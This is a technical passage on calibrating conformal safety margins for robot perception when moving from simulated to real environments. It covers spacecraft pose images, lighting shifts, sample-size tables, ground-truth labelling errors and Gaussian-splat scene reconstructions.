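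About 95% of the real Sunlamp images score between the synthetic thresholds for 70% and 95% coverage, a range that contains 25% of the synthetic images. These real images are therefore moderately harder than typical synthetic ones, but few are as hard as the hardest 5% of the synthetic set.

The translated thresholds help show how bad that worst twentieth is. At the 95% level, the untranslated threshold covers more real images than the translated one, so it must be larger. At the 90% level, it is only an eighth to a tenth as large, judging by the example disks. The untranslated threshold therefore rises at least about eightfold between the two levels. The most likely reason is that the network also fails badly on a small share of synthetic images, and at 95% these failures make the margin wide enough to absorb the difference in lighting.

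A network with fewer gross failures on synthetic images might not have had this protection. Anyone who has labelled real data for a check should therefore compare nominal and actual coverage at several levels. The same test scores can be used at every level, so this requires no extra data or testing.

### A second network on the same images

Dolgov used SPEED+ to test a simpler network that estimates the pose without marking points first. He calibrated it on 1,000 synthetic images for 90% coverage, with separate thresholds for orientation and position. The orientation region is a cone of angles around the estimate, and the position region is a sphere.

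Most of the network came from a standard image-recognition model. In one version Dolgov kept that part fixed, and in another he retrained its last stage on the synthetic images. He also trained each version with and without random changes to the lighting. The ranges in the table cover three training runs of each.

| Version | Cone half-angle | Coverage, synthetic | Coverage, Lightbox | Coverage, Sunlamp |
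|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 124–132° | 89–90% | 64–71% | 53–59% |
| Fixed, varied lighting | 136–138° | 89–91% | 75–76% | 70–71% |
| Retrained | 26–31° | 89–90% | 21–27% | 9–13% |
| Retrained, varied lighting | 28–33° | 91% | 33–38% | 13–15% |

Dolgov calculated how much each region would have to grow to restore 90% coverage on the real photographs, and found factors from 1.2 to 13. The small factors are for the fixed version's cones, which already contain about half of all possible orientations and are of little use to a navigator. The largest is for a position sphere whose radius would have to grow from 38 cm to about 5 m on Sunlamp, compared with an average distance to the satellite of about 6 m.

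The retrained version is the most accurate on both real photographs and synthetic images, but it has the lowest coverage because its synthetic errors shrank much more than its real errors, and the margin shrank with them. The effect is clearer in an earlier stage of the work, where more training images and richer image features reduced the fixed version's average synthetic error from 95° to 59°, but its Sunlamp error only from 117° to 114° (random guessing gives 126°). The cone narrowed from over 160° to between 124° and 135°, and coverage on Sunlamp fell from about 84% to between 53% and 65%.

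The legged robot's threshold fell from 0.75 to 0.65 m after Mei and colleagues trained its detector further in simulated rooms. The lower threshold is an improvement in real rooms only if the detector's errors there shrank by a similar amount.

The two studies used the same photographs and the same 90% coverage target, but Chenni and colleagues obtained 66% to 80% coverage, while Dolgov's retrained version obtained 9% to 38%. The images alone therefore don't determine how much coverage is lost. One possible reason is that Chenni and colleagues' disks widen when the network is less confident, while Dolgov's regions are the same size for every image, but the networks and scores differ in too many ways to be sure.

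Dolgov traces the mismatch to the renderer, which uses a fast reflection formula that misses sharp highlights on metal and foil, and which does not reproduce the hard shadows and saturated pixels of the Sunlamp photographs. In the synthetic images, 0.07% of pixels are at their maximum value, compared with 0.08% on Lightbox and 2.8% on Sunlamp. By this measure the synthetic images resemble photographs taken in diffuse light, which fits the smaller losses on Lightbox.

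Random lighting changes are a common remedy, and Dolgov chose his to imitate harsh sunlight. He varied brightness and contrast and added blur, noise and soft patches of glare. In the retrained version, this lowered the Lightbox error by about 15% in every training run, but the effect on Sunlamp was no larger than the differences between runs. He attributes this to the changes being smooth, like diffuse light, whereas direct light has sharp edges. A further experiment without blur, noise and glare did not settle whether he is right, and in the fixed version the changes helped more on Sunlamp. A simulator with random brightness may therefore not cover conditions such as low sun on a polished floor.

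Dolgov also used unlabelled real photographs to adjust some of the retrained network's internal averages. This reduced its errors on both real sets, but coverage reached only 24–40% on Lightbox and 11–20% on Sunlamp, because the margin still came from errors on synthetic images. Chenni and colleagues had far more success using unlabelled photographs to change the calibration images.

The loss also depends on distance. With the retrained version on Sunlamp, the position sphere covered 58% of the nearest fifth of the images and 0.1% of the farthest fifth. A margin that seems adequate in a test with nearby objects may fail completely for objects across a large hall. Dolgov describes his network as a diagnostic baseline that is not accurate enough for navigation, so the sizes of these losses are weak evidence of how much a well-engineered system would lose.

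### Photographs from a search-and-rescue arena

*Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) compared images of a simulated disaster arena with photographs of the same arena built in reality. Two networks from the software of a four-legged search-and-rescue robot had to recognise types of terrain, such as grass, gravel and wood.

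The first network labels some pixels and leaves the rest unlabelled. On simulated images it labelled 6.0% of the pixels, and 54% of the labels that the researchers could check were correct. On photographs it labelled only 1.0%, of which 98.5% were correct, and its confidence scores matched its accuracy much better. The network leaves even more of the scene unlabelled in photographs, so accuracy and confidence alone give the misleading impression that it works better on them.

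The score for a safety margin therefore has to count the objects the detector misses. The legged robot's score does this by comparing the boxes with all visible chairs. But enlarging boxes cannot help when the detector draws none, which may well happen in bad light. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this problem in a study of railway signals, where it kept two of three detectors from reaching the target.

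The second network classifies small patches of terrain, and its accuracy fell only from 60% to 58%. When Argüello Ron and colleagues calibrated it on simulated images with standard conformal prediction, the prediction set for every patch contained all five possible classes. Such a set always includes the correct class but gives the robot no useful information. The network's extreme confidence values caused this, rather than the switch to photographs, since the same thing happened on simulated test images. Adaptive conformal prediction came close to each coverage target on the photographs, with 90.7% coverage at the 90% level and an average of 3.5 classes per set. However, it needs the correct class after each prediction, which a robot in a collapsed building does not get.

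The test sets contained only 52 simulated images and 72 photographs, all of one arena. When Argüello Ron and colleagues accounted for similarity between patches from the same image, the terrain network's small decline was no longer distinguishable from chance. The photographs differ from the simulation in materials, texture and light, so the study does not measure the effect of lighting alone.

### From spacecraft to rooms

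The spacecraft percentages are not reliable estimates for an indoor robot. Tango is a single known object, mostly metal and foil, and it often appears against a black background. A living room has many unknown objects and softer light, and the robot may use a depth sensor that is much more or much less sensitive to sunlight than an ordinary camera.

Chenni and colleagues also use a different unit of calibration, the single image, while the legged robot gets one score per room, the worst of 2,000 positions. If glare affects 1% of the images, coverage per image can fall by at most one percentage point. But if it affects 1% of the positions in each room, any of those 20 positions could set the room's score, and the margin could be too small in every room.

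The mechanism that makes a simulated threshold too small does carry over. Something similar happened with a real robot on stairs, although its movement changed rather than the light. *ELLIPSE* (2026) reports that calibration on clean demonstrations gave the smallest regions and the worst coverage when an operator made the robot turn sharply and zigzag. Calibration on artificially varied data improved coverage considerably but made the regions much larger, the same trade-off as with the translated images.

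Direct evidence on lighting is harder to find for ground vehicles. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that changes in lighting may violate exchangeability in driving and leaves the remedy to future work. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* lists only one conformal method for adverse driving conditions, and the coverage reported for that method is averaged over all conditions. Such an average could look acceptable even if the method failed on most night-time images.

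Engineers with a laboratory like the legged robot's could test the effect of light directly by computing the score for each arrangement of chairs three times, with the blinds open, with the blinds closed and with only the lamps on. The chairs would stay in place, so any difference between the three scores would come from the light. With 30 arrangements, the engineers could calibrate the threshold under one kind of light and count how many scores exceed it under another. They would have to repeat the test in other buildings to learn how much the effect varies.

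## Calibrating in real environments

Calibration data that a robot records in a real living room contains the true sensor errors, so nobody has to model them. It includes the effects of window glare, a glass table and the cables behind the desk, even if no engineer thought of them. It also preserves how errors occur together, such as when low sun spoils every view of one corner at once.

Real recordings are still unrepresentative if a person steers the robot during calibration but not in use, as in the stair-climbing tests mentioned earlier. The team behind *ELLIPSE* recorded lidar scans with a four-legged Spot robot on 25 real staircases and used 21 for training, two for calibration and two for deployment tests. The robot predicts five points along its path, each with a region that should contain the correct point 90% of the time. After calibration on clean demonstrations by people, the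 regions contained the correct point only 49% to 73% of the time, depending on the point, when the robot climbed by itself. The team then added scans that imitate a robot slightly off the ideal path to the calibration data, and the same network reached 73% to 91%. The calibration staircases were the same both times, so much of the loss probably came from how people had steered the robot. (The team calibrated by isotonic regression, a curve-fitting method that lacks conformal prediction's guarantee for small samples.)

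### Rooms that engineers can get into

Engineers tend to calibrate where they have access, usually in their laboratory, colleagues' flats or volunteers' homes, and mostly during working hours. The resulting convenience sample breaks exchangeability if the reason for including a room is related to its score.

Suppose a company asks to visit the homes of randomly chosen customers, and 70% agree. A margin calibrated in those homes covers 85% of the homes of customers who would agree, but the company has no scores from the rest. If the margin failed in all the rest, coverage across all customers' homes would be 70% of 85%, or about 60%. If only one customer in ten agreed, the guaranteed coverage would fall to 8.5%. To claim more, the company has to assume that customers who refuse have homes like everyone else's, which is doubtful if some refuse because their home is untidy.

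Paying for visits would raise the response rate. The company could also have its installers record the room at every twentieth installation, which would include customers who never volunteer for studies. Recording at random times during the robot's working hours would avoid a set that contains only daylight scenes.

Published campaigns with real robots do not sample in this way. In the largest recent one, *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven institutions compared seven control programs for a robot arm. They ran 612 side-by-side comparisons and then tried the other five programs on each task, for a total of 4,284 trials in dozens of scenes. The evaluators chose the scenes and tasks themselves, and Atreya and colleagues consider it an advantage that the tasks can get harder as the programs improve. That suits a ranking, but it would bias a calibration set,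 because choosing tasks of a suitable difficulty means selecting for the score. The evaluators also graded progress and stated a preference instead of measuring object positions, so their results do not provide a margin.

Other campaigns take place in laboratories. *ScaleEvals* (2026) compares five control programs in four tabletop and room-sized setups with five to seven objects each. Acrylic barriers keep the objects within reach, and the view above the cubicle dividers substitutes for the variety of real backgrounds. *RARA* (2026) tests each program in 10 real trials per task, repeated three times, and records the layout, object positions and distracting objects for every trial.

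Real-world robot evaluations usually consist of 20 to 40 trials, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Few trials can run in parallel, and people often have to reset the scene and log the result each time. The paper's method for estimating a robot's success rate assumes that the real environments are independent draws from the deployment distribution. A calibration set must meet the same condition for the dataset-conditional guarantee to hold.

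### How many environments

With few environments, engineers have to use the largest calibration score as the threshold. It covers less than $1-\varepsilon$ of deployment environments only if all $N$ calibration environments came from the easiest $1-\varepsilon$. For independent draws, this has a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, so 99% confidence requires

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N\le 0.01,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

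A similar calculation gives the number of environments at which the second-largest score is enough.

| Coverage, with 99% confidence | Environments needed to use the largest score | Environments needed to use the second-largest score |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 29 | 42 |
| 90% | 44 | 64 |
| 95% | 90 | 130 |
| 99% | 459 | 662 |

A study with 20 trials therefore cannot support 85% coverage at this confidence, and one with 40 cannot support 90%, even if every trial is in a different, randomly chosen home. Rooms in the same building provide less evidence than independent ones. The legged robot's hardware test had 30 layouts, just over the minimum for 85%, but all were in one room.

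Using the largest score usually makes the margin much wider than necessary. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores (mean 0.40 m, standard deviation 0.20 m), a margin of 0.61 m covers 85% of environments. The next table shows the margins from calibration sets of different sizes at 99% confidence.

| Environments | Score used as the margin | Median margin | Range in nine out of ten calibration sets |
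|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 29th smallest (the largest) | 0.80 m | 0.66–0.98 m |
| 100 | 94th smallest | 0.70 m | 0.64–0.77 m |
| 400 | 357th smallest | 0.65 m | 0.62–0.67 m |

Two teams that each calibrated the same robot in 29 homes could easily end up with margins that differ by 20 cm. Adding environments makes the margin narrower and more stable, but the first 70 or so help more than the next 300.

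Severe detector failures make the instability worse. Suppose the detector fails badly in 3% of homes, where it would need a margin of 2 m. A set of 29 homes has a 59% chance of including at least one such home, which makes the margin 2 m. Otherwise the margin is around 0.80 m. A set of 400 homes includes about 12 such homes, but they hardly affect the margin because the threshold already leaves 43 scores above it.

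Ward and colleagues had even fewer cases, and set the alarm threshold for their data-centre robot at the 85% level from seven normal runs. A threshold set at the largest of seven independent scores covers less than 85% of normal runs about 32% of the time. To reduce the influence of any one split, they randomly halved their 14 held-out normal runs 32 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. With their best score, the monitor raised no alarm in 87.9% of the normal test runs, plus or minus 17 points.

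Ward and colleagues write that coverage did not always match the 85% level. They take this to imply that the two halves may differ in distribution, and they suspect the small number of runs is the cause. The small number is enough to explain the mismatch. If the threshold is the largest of seven scores, coverage across random halves of any 14 runs without ties averages 87.5%, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

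### The cost of 800,000 views

To collect 800,000 views in real rooms, as many as the legged robot had in simulation, engineers would need ground truth (the true obstacle positions) for each view. Even the minimum of 29 rooms requires 58,000 views.

A route through all 2,000 positions in an 8 by 8 metre room is roughly 360 metres long. Driving it takes seven and a half minutes at 0.8 m/s, the highest speed the planner could command in the hardware test. But a camera with a 70-degree field of view needs six images to cover every direction. If the robot stops at each position and takes ten seconds to turn full circle, one room takes more than five and a half hours, 29 rooms take about 165 hours and 400 rooms take over 2,200. A ring of six identical cameras would save most of this time.

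Visiting fewer positions takes less time but makes the scores too low. If engineers measure at a random 200 of the 2,000 positions, they find the worst position in only a tenth of the rooms. If they recorded only the robot's normal route, the margin would be valid only for the planner that chose that route.

If the furniture doesn't move, engineers can label each chair once instead of in every view. They survey each room once and record the robot's position and heading for every view, then calculate where each chair should appear and whether another chair hides it. With an average of three chairs per room, 400 rooms have 1,200 chairs to label, but the engineers still need accurate robot positions for 800,000 views.

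### Ground truth and its errors

Motion-capture systems like the one Dixit and colleagues used in their test room use fixed cameras to track markers on each object, often to within about a millimetre. Installing the cameras makes sense in a laboratory but hardly in hundreds of homes.

In a home, engineers can scan the room from several points with a laser scanner on a tripod, merge the scans and draw a box around each piece of furniture. Drawing the boxes in the robot's own depth data is quicker, but the labels then include the sensor's errors. If the depth camera misses a chair leg, the person drawing the box may miss it too, and the score will not show that the detector failed. Laser scans can similarly miss glass, because it lets most of the light through.

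*ELLIPSE* takes the correct points from the path the operator drove instead of having people label them, which it calls "costly and error-prone". Using the driven path requires no extra work but assumes that the path was the right one.

If every side of every labelled box is within $e$ of its true position, the score is wrong by at most $e$, because an enlargement that covers the true box needs at most $e$ more to cover the labelled one, and vice versa. Adding $e$ to the threshold therefore restores the guarantee. This correction does not account for objects missing from the labels.

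Errors in the robot's recorded heading can be larger. An error of one degree shifts a chair 5 metres away by about 9 cm. The score comes from the worst of 2,000 views, which tends to be one where the heading was wrong, so independent heading errors widen the margin even if the detector is perfect.

A gross mistake, such as a box on the wrong side of a table, can raise a room's score to 2 metres. If the largest score is the threshold, that one mistake sets the margin for every robot. This is a good reason to use 42 environments instead of 29 for 85% coverage, since the second-largest score can then be the threshold.

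Engineers should recheck the labels in every room, or in rooms chosen without looking at the scores. If they recheck only rooms with high scores, they correct the mistakes that raised scores but not those that lowered them, so the margin comes out too small.

### When the calibration set gets old

A calibration set becomes outdated when the population of environments changes, for example if the company starts selling to warehouses. Moving a chair in a room does not make the set outdated, because each episode counts as a new environment and the rearranged room is still a draw from the same population.

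Seasons can cause such a change, since a set recorded in June contains no low winter sun and no Christmas trees. Spreading the visits over a year fixes this without extra visits, but it delays the product. Sensors also wear, so a set recorded with new cameras does not represent a three-year-old fleet. If older robots are available, engineers can record with them in the same proportions as in the fleet.

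Ward and colleagues recommend adapting or refitting the threshold in long deployments. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), which is about software agents, calls recalibration on fresh data the standard remedy when an update changes the system.

Engineers can calibrate a new detector on the same camera without revisiting the rooms if they kept the raw sensor data and the ground truth. They run the new detector on the old recordings and compute new scores. This works as long as the rooms are still representative and the engineers did not use them to train or select the new detector. A new camera model or a different mounting height requires new recordings.

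Deciding when to recalibrate is harder if nothing obvious has changed. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a robot that tests whether its old calibration scores are still exchangeable with the incoming ones. If the test rejects exchangeability, the robot replaces the old threshold with one that it adapts during operation. This works for forecasts of obstacle movements, but a robot that puts boxes around chairs lacks the feedback needed to adapt its threshold, so engineers have to visit and label a new sample of rooms.

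Engineers who test a robot in only a few rooms can miss a serious decline. Suppose the failure rate has doubled from 15% to 30%, and the engineers raise an alarm if the robot fails in at least 9 of 30 new rooms. They would detect the change only 57% of the time. If the rate were still 15%, they would have a 3% chance of a false alarm. With 60 rooms and a threshold of 15 failures, they would detect the change about 84% of the time, with the same chance of a false alarm.

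But 60 new rooms are more than enough to recalibrate at the 85% level. The 58th smallest of their scores gives a new threshold with 99% confidence, whether or not the old one failed. Engineers who are going to visit 60 rooms anyway may as well plan from the start to replace the old threshold.

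## Calibrating in simulated scenes built from real data

Once engineers have scanned a home, they can run the robot in the simulated copy as often as they like. They can move the chairs, add a table or replace the detector and have new scores by the next morning, without another visit. The scores are useful for calibration only if the copy matches the real home in the ways that affect the detector. That depends on how much of the copy comes from measurements and how much its builders made up.

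### What comes from the real place

| Type of scene | Object shapes | Placement | Lighting | Sensor errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer-made furniture (3D-FRONT), placed by a program | Modelled on real products | Invented | Invented | Invented |
| Scanned objects (YCB, ScanObjectNN), placed by a program | Measured | Invented | Invented | Invented |
| Scanned rooms | Measured | Real, on the day of the scan | Recorded and fixed | Invented |
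| Gaussian-splat reconstructions | Estimated from photographs | Real, on the day of the scan | Recorded and fixed | Invented |
| Learned video simulators | Learned from video | Taken from a starting image | Learned | Learned for the cameras in the training videos |

The legged robot's simulated rooms belong in the first row. Using scanned objects would have given the rooms real shapes, but the layouts would still have been invented, and a chair would have been under a desk only if the program put it there. YCB consists mostly of household items small enough for a robot hand, so it suits robot arms better than robots that need to avoid chairs. ScanObjectNN contains objects cut out of scans of real rooms, including chairs, but many have gaps where the scanner's view was blocked.

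Another method, *asset retrieval*, keeps the layout of a photographed room but replaces each object with a similar model from a library. A chair is then in the right place, for example, but its legs may have the wrong thickness. *ReaDy-Go* (2026), which trains robots to navigate around moving obstacles, lists asset retrieval alongside Gaussian splatting as a way to rebuild a particular place.

*SimFoundry* (2026) uses "digital twin" for a strict replica of a real scene and "digital cousin" for a variation that has different objects but keeps the kind of scene and what a robot can do there. A twin preserves the real layout, but how representative a set of cousins is depends on the rule that generated it.

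Learned video simulators are neural networks that predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's action. They are currently the least suitable type for calibration because they output images without the true obstacle positions needed to compute a score.

None of the reconstruction methods reproduces the errors of the robot's own depth sensor. Engineers whose robot has a stereo camera could render a left and a right image and run the camera's matching software on them, which would reproduce some of the errors it makes on blank walls. They would have to model the noise of a time-of-flight camera.

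### From a video to a simulated room

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, describe a reconstruction pipeline for robot arms at tables. A room full of chairs would need much the same steps:

1. **Capture.** Someone films the scene slowly for two to five minutes, trying to cover every visible surface. A printed board of known size lies in view.
2. **Camera poses.** A program called COLMAP finds the same details in many frames and calculates where the camera was for each one. Images from a single camera do not reveal absolute size, so the board sets the scale.
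3. **Appearance.** Gaussian splatting represents the scene as a large number of small, partly transparent coloured blobs. An optimiser adjusts their positions, sizes, orientations, colours and opacities until the rendered images match the video. Jain and colleagues use flat discs instead of solid blobs because discs follow surfaces more closely.
4. **Collision surfaces.** The robot can't bump into a cloud of blobs. The software therefore calculates the distance to the scene from many viewpoints and merges the results into a three-dimensional grid, in which each cell stores its distance to the nearest surface. It then draws a mesh of triangles where that distance is zero.
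5. **Robot model.** A separate video provides splats of the robot. The software attaches each one to a part of the arm, so that it moves with the joints.
6. **Movable objects.** A generative network called TRELLIS turns a few photographs of each object into a three-dimensional model and fills in any sides that the photographs do not show.
7. **Rendering.** The simulator draws what the robot's cameras would see, using the splats for appearance and the mesh for physical contact.

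A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total. To calibrate a chair detector, engineers would also have to mark the chairs in the mesh and add a model of the depth sensor. They could then run the detector from all 2,000 positions.

Parts of a finished scene are generated rather than measured. In Jain and colleagues' pipeline, TRELLIS generates the unseen sides of objects. Other systems remove objects from the scanned scene and must fill in what was behind them. *GASE* (2026) describes a system that films rooms with several panoramic cameras, erases the movable objects from the images, and fills the gaps with a second network before building the splats. In its largest test scene, the system extracted objects from only 67% of the frames in which they appeared, and traces of an object can remain in the other frames.

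### Where reconstructions go wrong

Reconstructions have holes where the cameras did not record a surface, often under tables and behind sofas. They also have floaters, which are stray blobs in mid-air that happened to improve the match with a few frames, and flat surfaces can come out warped. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) studies these defects for two-armed robots with wide-angle wrist cameras.

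The defects can make a calibrated margin too large or too small. A floater in front of a chair can hide it from the detector and raise the room's score. Because that score is the worst score among 2,000 views, a single badly rendered view can set it, and the margin then covers an error that would not occur in the real room. A part missing from the mesh has the opposite effect, because the detector gets no penalty for overlooking it.

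Chair legs are at particular risk because a grid with 2 cm cells can easily lose a leg 2 cm across. The splats may still show the leg, in which case inspecting the rendered images would not reveal that the ground truth is wrong.

Glass and mirrors break the assumption that every camera sees the same surface at a given point. The frames show the floor through a glass table, so the reconstruction may contain a floor and no tabletop. A mirror looks like an opening into a second room, so the reconstruction tends to include that room behind the wall. A real depth camera also makes errors on glass and mirrors, but they are different errors, so the two do not cancel out.

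Images also get worse farther from the capture camera's path. Nishizawa and colleagues cite tests in which image quality was 3 to 12 decibels lower in parts of a scene that the camera had not captured than at viewpoints between neighbouring frames, which means the mean squared pixel error was 2 to 16 times as large. A person films at chest height, but a small legged robot looks at chairs from below the seat, so most of its views would be far from the path. Engineers can avoid much of this problem by filming at the robot's height.

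Nishizawa and colleagues compared standard measures of image quality with how well each reconstruction ranked control programs. They found no measure that identifies unusable scenes in general, and they conclude that their results do not yet provide a reliable rule for accepting a scene.

A reconstruction keeps the lighting from the time of capture, so when an engineer moves a chair, its old shadow can stay on the floor and the chair may cast no new one. Jain and colleagues suspect that slight differences in lighting and missing shadows between objects explain most of the remaining gap in their scenes. Filming at several times of day would capture real variation in lighting, and image translation could add more.

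### Robot arms in reconstructed scenes

Most of the evidence on these simulations comes from robot arms. Researchers usually run several control programs in a real scene and its simulated copy, then compare the programs' average success in the two.

Jain and colleagues built simulated copies of six real scenes at two institutions. They ran each control program 20 times in every real scene and 50 times in its copy. The correlation between real and simulated performance averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. They name only four control programs. If scores are normally distributed, two unrelated sets of four would reach a correlation of at least 0.81 about one time in ten, so a high correlation in a single scene is weak evidence. Six such results are much harder to explain by chance, even though the programs were the same each time.

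Before testing the programs in simulation, Jain and colleagues trained them further on about 350 demonstrations from 15 other simulated scenes. Without this training, the correlation between simulated and real results was too low to rank the programs. They also ran tests with real movement and simulated images, and the results suggested that the images were the main source of error.

Ctrl-World, a learned video simulator, was tried on the same problem. It often hallucinated heavily when the robot handled objects, and it clearly misranked some programs.

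Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, got similar correlations without training on simulated data. Their robot packed a plush toy into a box, threaded a rope through a clip and pushed a T-shaped block. They scanned the workspace with a phone and adjusted the scan's colours to match the robot's cameras. They modelled each object as masses joined by springs and fitted the stiffness to a video of a person handling the object. The table gives the correlation between real and simulated success rates, with 16 to 27 starting positions per task.

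| Simulation | Toy | Rope | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Without colour adjustment | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Without fitted physics | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Standard simulator (IsaacLab) | – | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The second row uses the same geometry and physics as the first but does not correct the difference between a phone's colours and the robot camera's colours. This difference alone lowered the correlation for the block from 0.92 to 0.53, so colour mismatch is a risk when calibrating with colour cameras. Even with the full method, simulated and real success rates differed for some programs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to remaining gaps in appearance and physics and to the small number of trials.

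Nishizawa and colleagues tested pairs of control programs on three tasks in three scenes. The same program won in simulation and in the real trials in eight of nine comparisons, a level of agreement expected by chance about 2% of the time. They do not claim that the success rates match. One reason to expect a mismatch is that their simulator attaches an object to the gripper as soon as both fingers touch it, so the robot rarely drops anything.

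*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest match, in absolute terms, between simulated and real success rates. The study ran six control programs on seven tabletop tasks with a humanoid robot. Averaged over the tasks, each program's success rate in simulation was within five percentage points of its rate in reality. The best program succeeded 64.9% of the time in simulation and 65.7% in reality.

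However, the simulator and the robot ran different versions of each program. Wang and colleagues adapted each program with simulated data before running it in the simulator, and they state that they do not assume the two versions are identical. They produced much of this data by replaying real recordings in simulation. If a replay failed, they shifted the object's starting position slightly and tried again, which removes some of the cases where simulation and reality disagree.

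This is acceptable for ranking programs, but a conformal guarantee requires the same fixed detector in calibration and deployment. Engineers could calibrate and deploy the adapted version, but they would then have to watch for an effect Dolgov saw in spacecraft images. Training on synthetic data reduced errors on synthetic images much more than on real ones, which left the margin too small.

### Navigation in scanned buildings

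In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, an early example of pairing real and simulated scenes for mobile robots, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) put obstacles in a laboratory, scanned each arrangement, and ran nine navigation models both in the scan and on a real robot. With the simulator settings from a public competition that year, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18.

Much of the gap arose because the simulator let a robot slide along a wall after hitting it, and the models had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot stopped on contact. After Kadian and colleagues tuned the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844. They chose the settings for their high correlation, so it might be lower for a new set of models. On a measure that includes path length, the tuned simulator ranked five of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order, down from nine before tuning.

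Sliding would not have affected the legged robot's score, which depends only on the detector's output at each sampled position. This is an advantage of calibrating on detection errors in simulation, because friction and contact are among the hardest things to model.

In *NavGSim*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026) reconstructed an office of about 700 square metres from a walk-through with a handheld camera and lidar. They divided the space into sections, built splats for each, and used coarser splats for distant areas. They trained a navigation model in the simulated office to find nine targets, such as the lift and the pantry, and tested it on a four-legged robot. *GASE* includes a smaller navigation test with three tasks.

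| Test | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, nine trained targets | 98.3% | 69.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, two new targets | 80.8% | 69.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, nine targets, ordinary splats | 80.8% | 13.7% |
| *GASE*, average of three tasks | 66.7% | 100% |

In the first row, the failure rate is 1.7% in simulation and 30.8% in reality, about 18 times as high. The same type of splat performed better in both settings, so someone using simulation to choose between the two types would have chosen correctly. The simulated failure rate would still have been badly wrong as a safety figure.

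The last row shows a mismatch in the other direction, which the paper attributes to stricter collisions in simulation. Judging by the success rates, each task probably had only a handful of trials, so the size of the difference is uncertain. *GASE* also tested a robot arm on three tasks. When trained in simulation, the arm succeeded about as often in the real world (60–73%) as when trained on real data (67–73%). This is evidence that the scenes are good for training, but scenes can be good for training without producing the right distribution of errors.

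### Perfect correlation, insufficient margin

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers should validate a simulator with paired real measurements instead of relying on visual realism. That is sound advice, but a high correlation with those measurements does not make the simulator suitable for calibration.

Suppose every room's real score is exactly 0.10 m higher than its simulated score. The correlation between the two is then 1, but in the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the simulated threshold of 0.61 m covers only 70% of real rooms instead of the intended 85%. Adding a constant to the scores or multiplying them by a positive factor changes the margin but not the correlation.

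A valid threshold does not need correlation between simulated and real scores either. If simulated and real rooms are independent draws from the same population, their scores have the same distribution and the threshold is correct. The correlation between the two lists of scores is still about zero, because each simulated room is drawn independently of the real room it is paired with.

The published correlations are even less useful for calibration, because each data point is the average performance of one control program, not the error in one room. A high correlation is easy to achieve with a few programs that differ greatly in performance. In Wang and colleagues' real trials, three programs succeeded 54–66% of the time on average and the other three 2–7%. A crude simulator that predicted 60% success for each of the good programs and 5% for each of the poor ones would have a correlation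 of 0.99 with these results, although it could not rank the programs within either group. The *Practical Recipe* paper points out that correlation becomes unstable when all the programs are similarly good.

Simulated results can correlate highly with real ones even when the simulated scenes don't copy the real scenes. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated results for picking up objects and 752 real trials from RoboArena, where evaluators at seven institutions chose their own scenes. Jain and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between their simulated scores and RoboArena's. Good control programs tend to be good in many places, so simulated tests can rank them correctly even if the scenes don't represent the places where a robot will work.

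Averages also don't show the tail of the error distribution, which determines the threshold. Suppose the detector needs a margin of 0.20 m in every simulated room, but 0.10 m in three quarters of real rooms and 0.50 m in the rest. Both averages are 0.20 m, but the threshold set in simulation fails in a quarter of real rooms. A simulator that is slightly too clean could produce this pattern, with small errors nearly everywhere and none of the large ones that a reflective floor or a missing chair leg would cause.

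A strong correlation between simulated and real scores for individual rooms would still be valuable, because engineers could use a few paired measurements to find the missing 10 cm and add it to the margin. But the justification for the margin would then come from the real measurements. The direct test of a simulated threshold is to count how many real rooms have scores above it, and none of these studies of reconstructed scenes reports that number.

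### Truth, viewpoints and variants

Calibration measurements take much less time in reconstructed scenes than in real ones. Measuring 2,000 positions in each of 400 real rooms would take more than 2,200 hours with a single camera. In simulation, the same measurements require 4.8 million images if six images cover every direction at each position. Zhang and colleagues' simulator runs at 5 to 30 frames per second on one graphics processor, including the physics. At 30 frames per second, the images would take 44 hours, or less with several processors.

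The simulator also provides the exact position of the camera and of every surface in the mesh, so the robot's recorded heading has no errors. The mesh may still be wrong. Liu and colleagues state that their collision surfaces are accurate to within 5 cm, but they report no measurements to support this. If the figure is right and the mesh isn't missing any parts, adding 5 cm to the threshold covers the error, as it would for imprecise hand-drawn labels.

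Engineers can also change one thing at a time, such as turning the same chairs by 45 degrees, adding a fifth chair or lowering the camera, and see how much the score rises. Such tests show which features of a home are worth recording in a customer survey, even if the simulated scores are too low overall. The tests require a scene with separate, movable objects. Jain and colleagues' scenes allow this, but Liu and colleagues' simulator does not support adding or removing objects after reconstruction.

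### A thousand variants of ten homes

Because variants take almost no effort to generate, an engineer could scan ten homes and create 100 furniture arrangements in each. The resulting 1,000 environments would contain only ten floor plans, ten sets of windows and the furniture of ten households. Any object missing from all ten homes, such as a glass table, would be missing from every environment.

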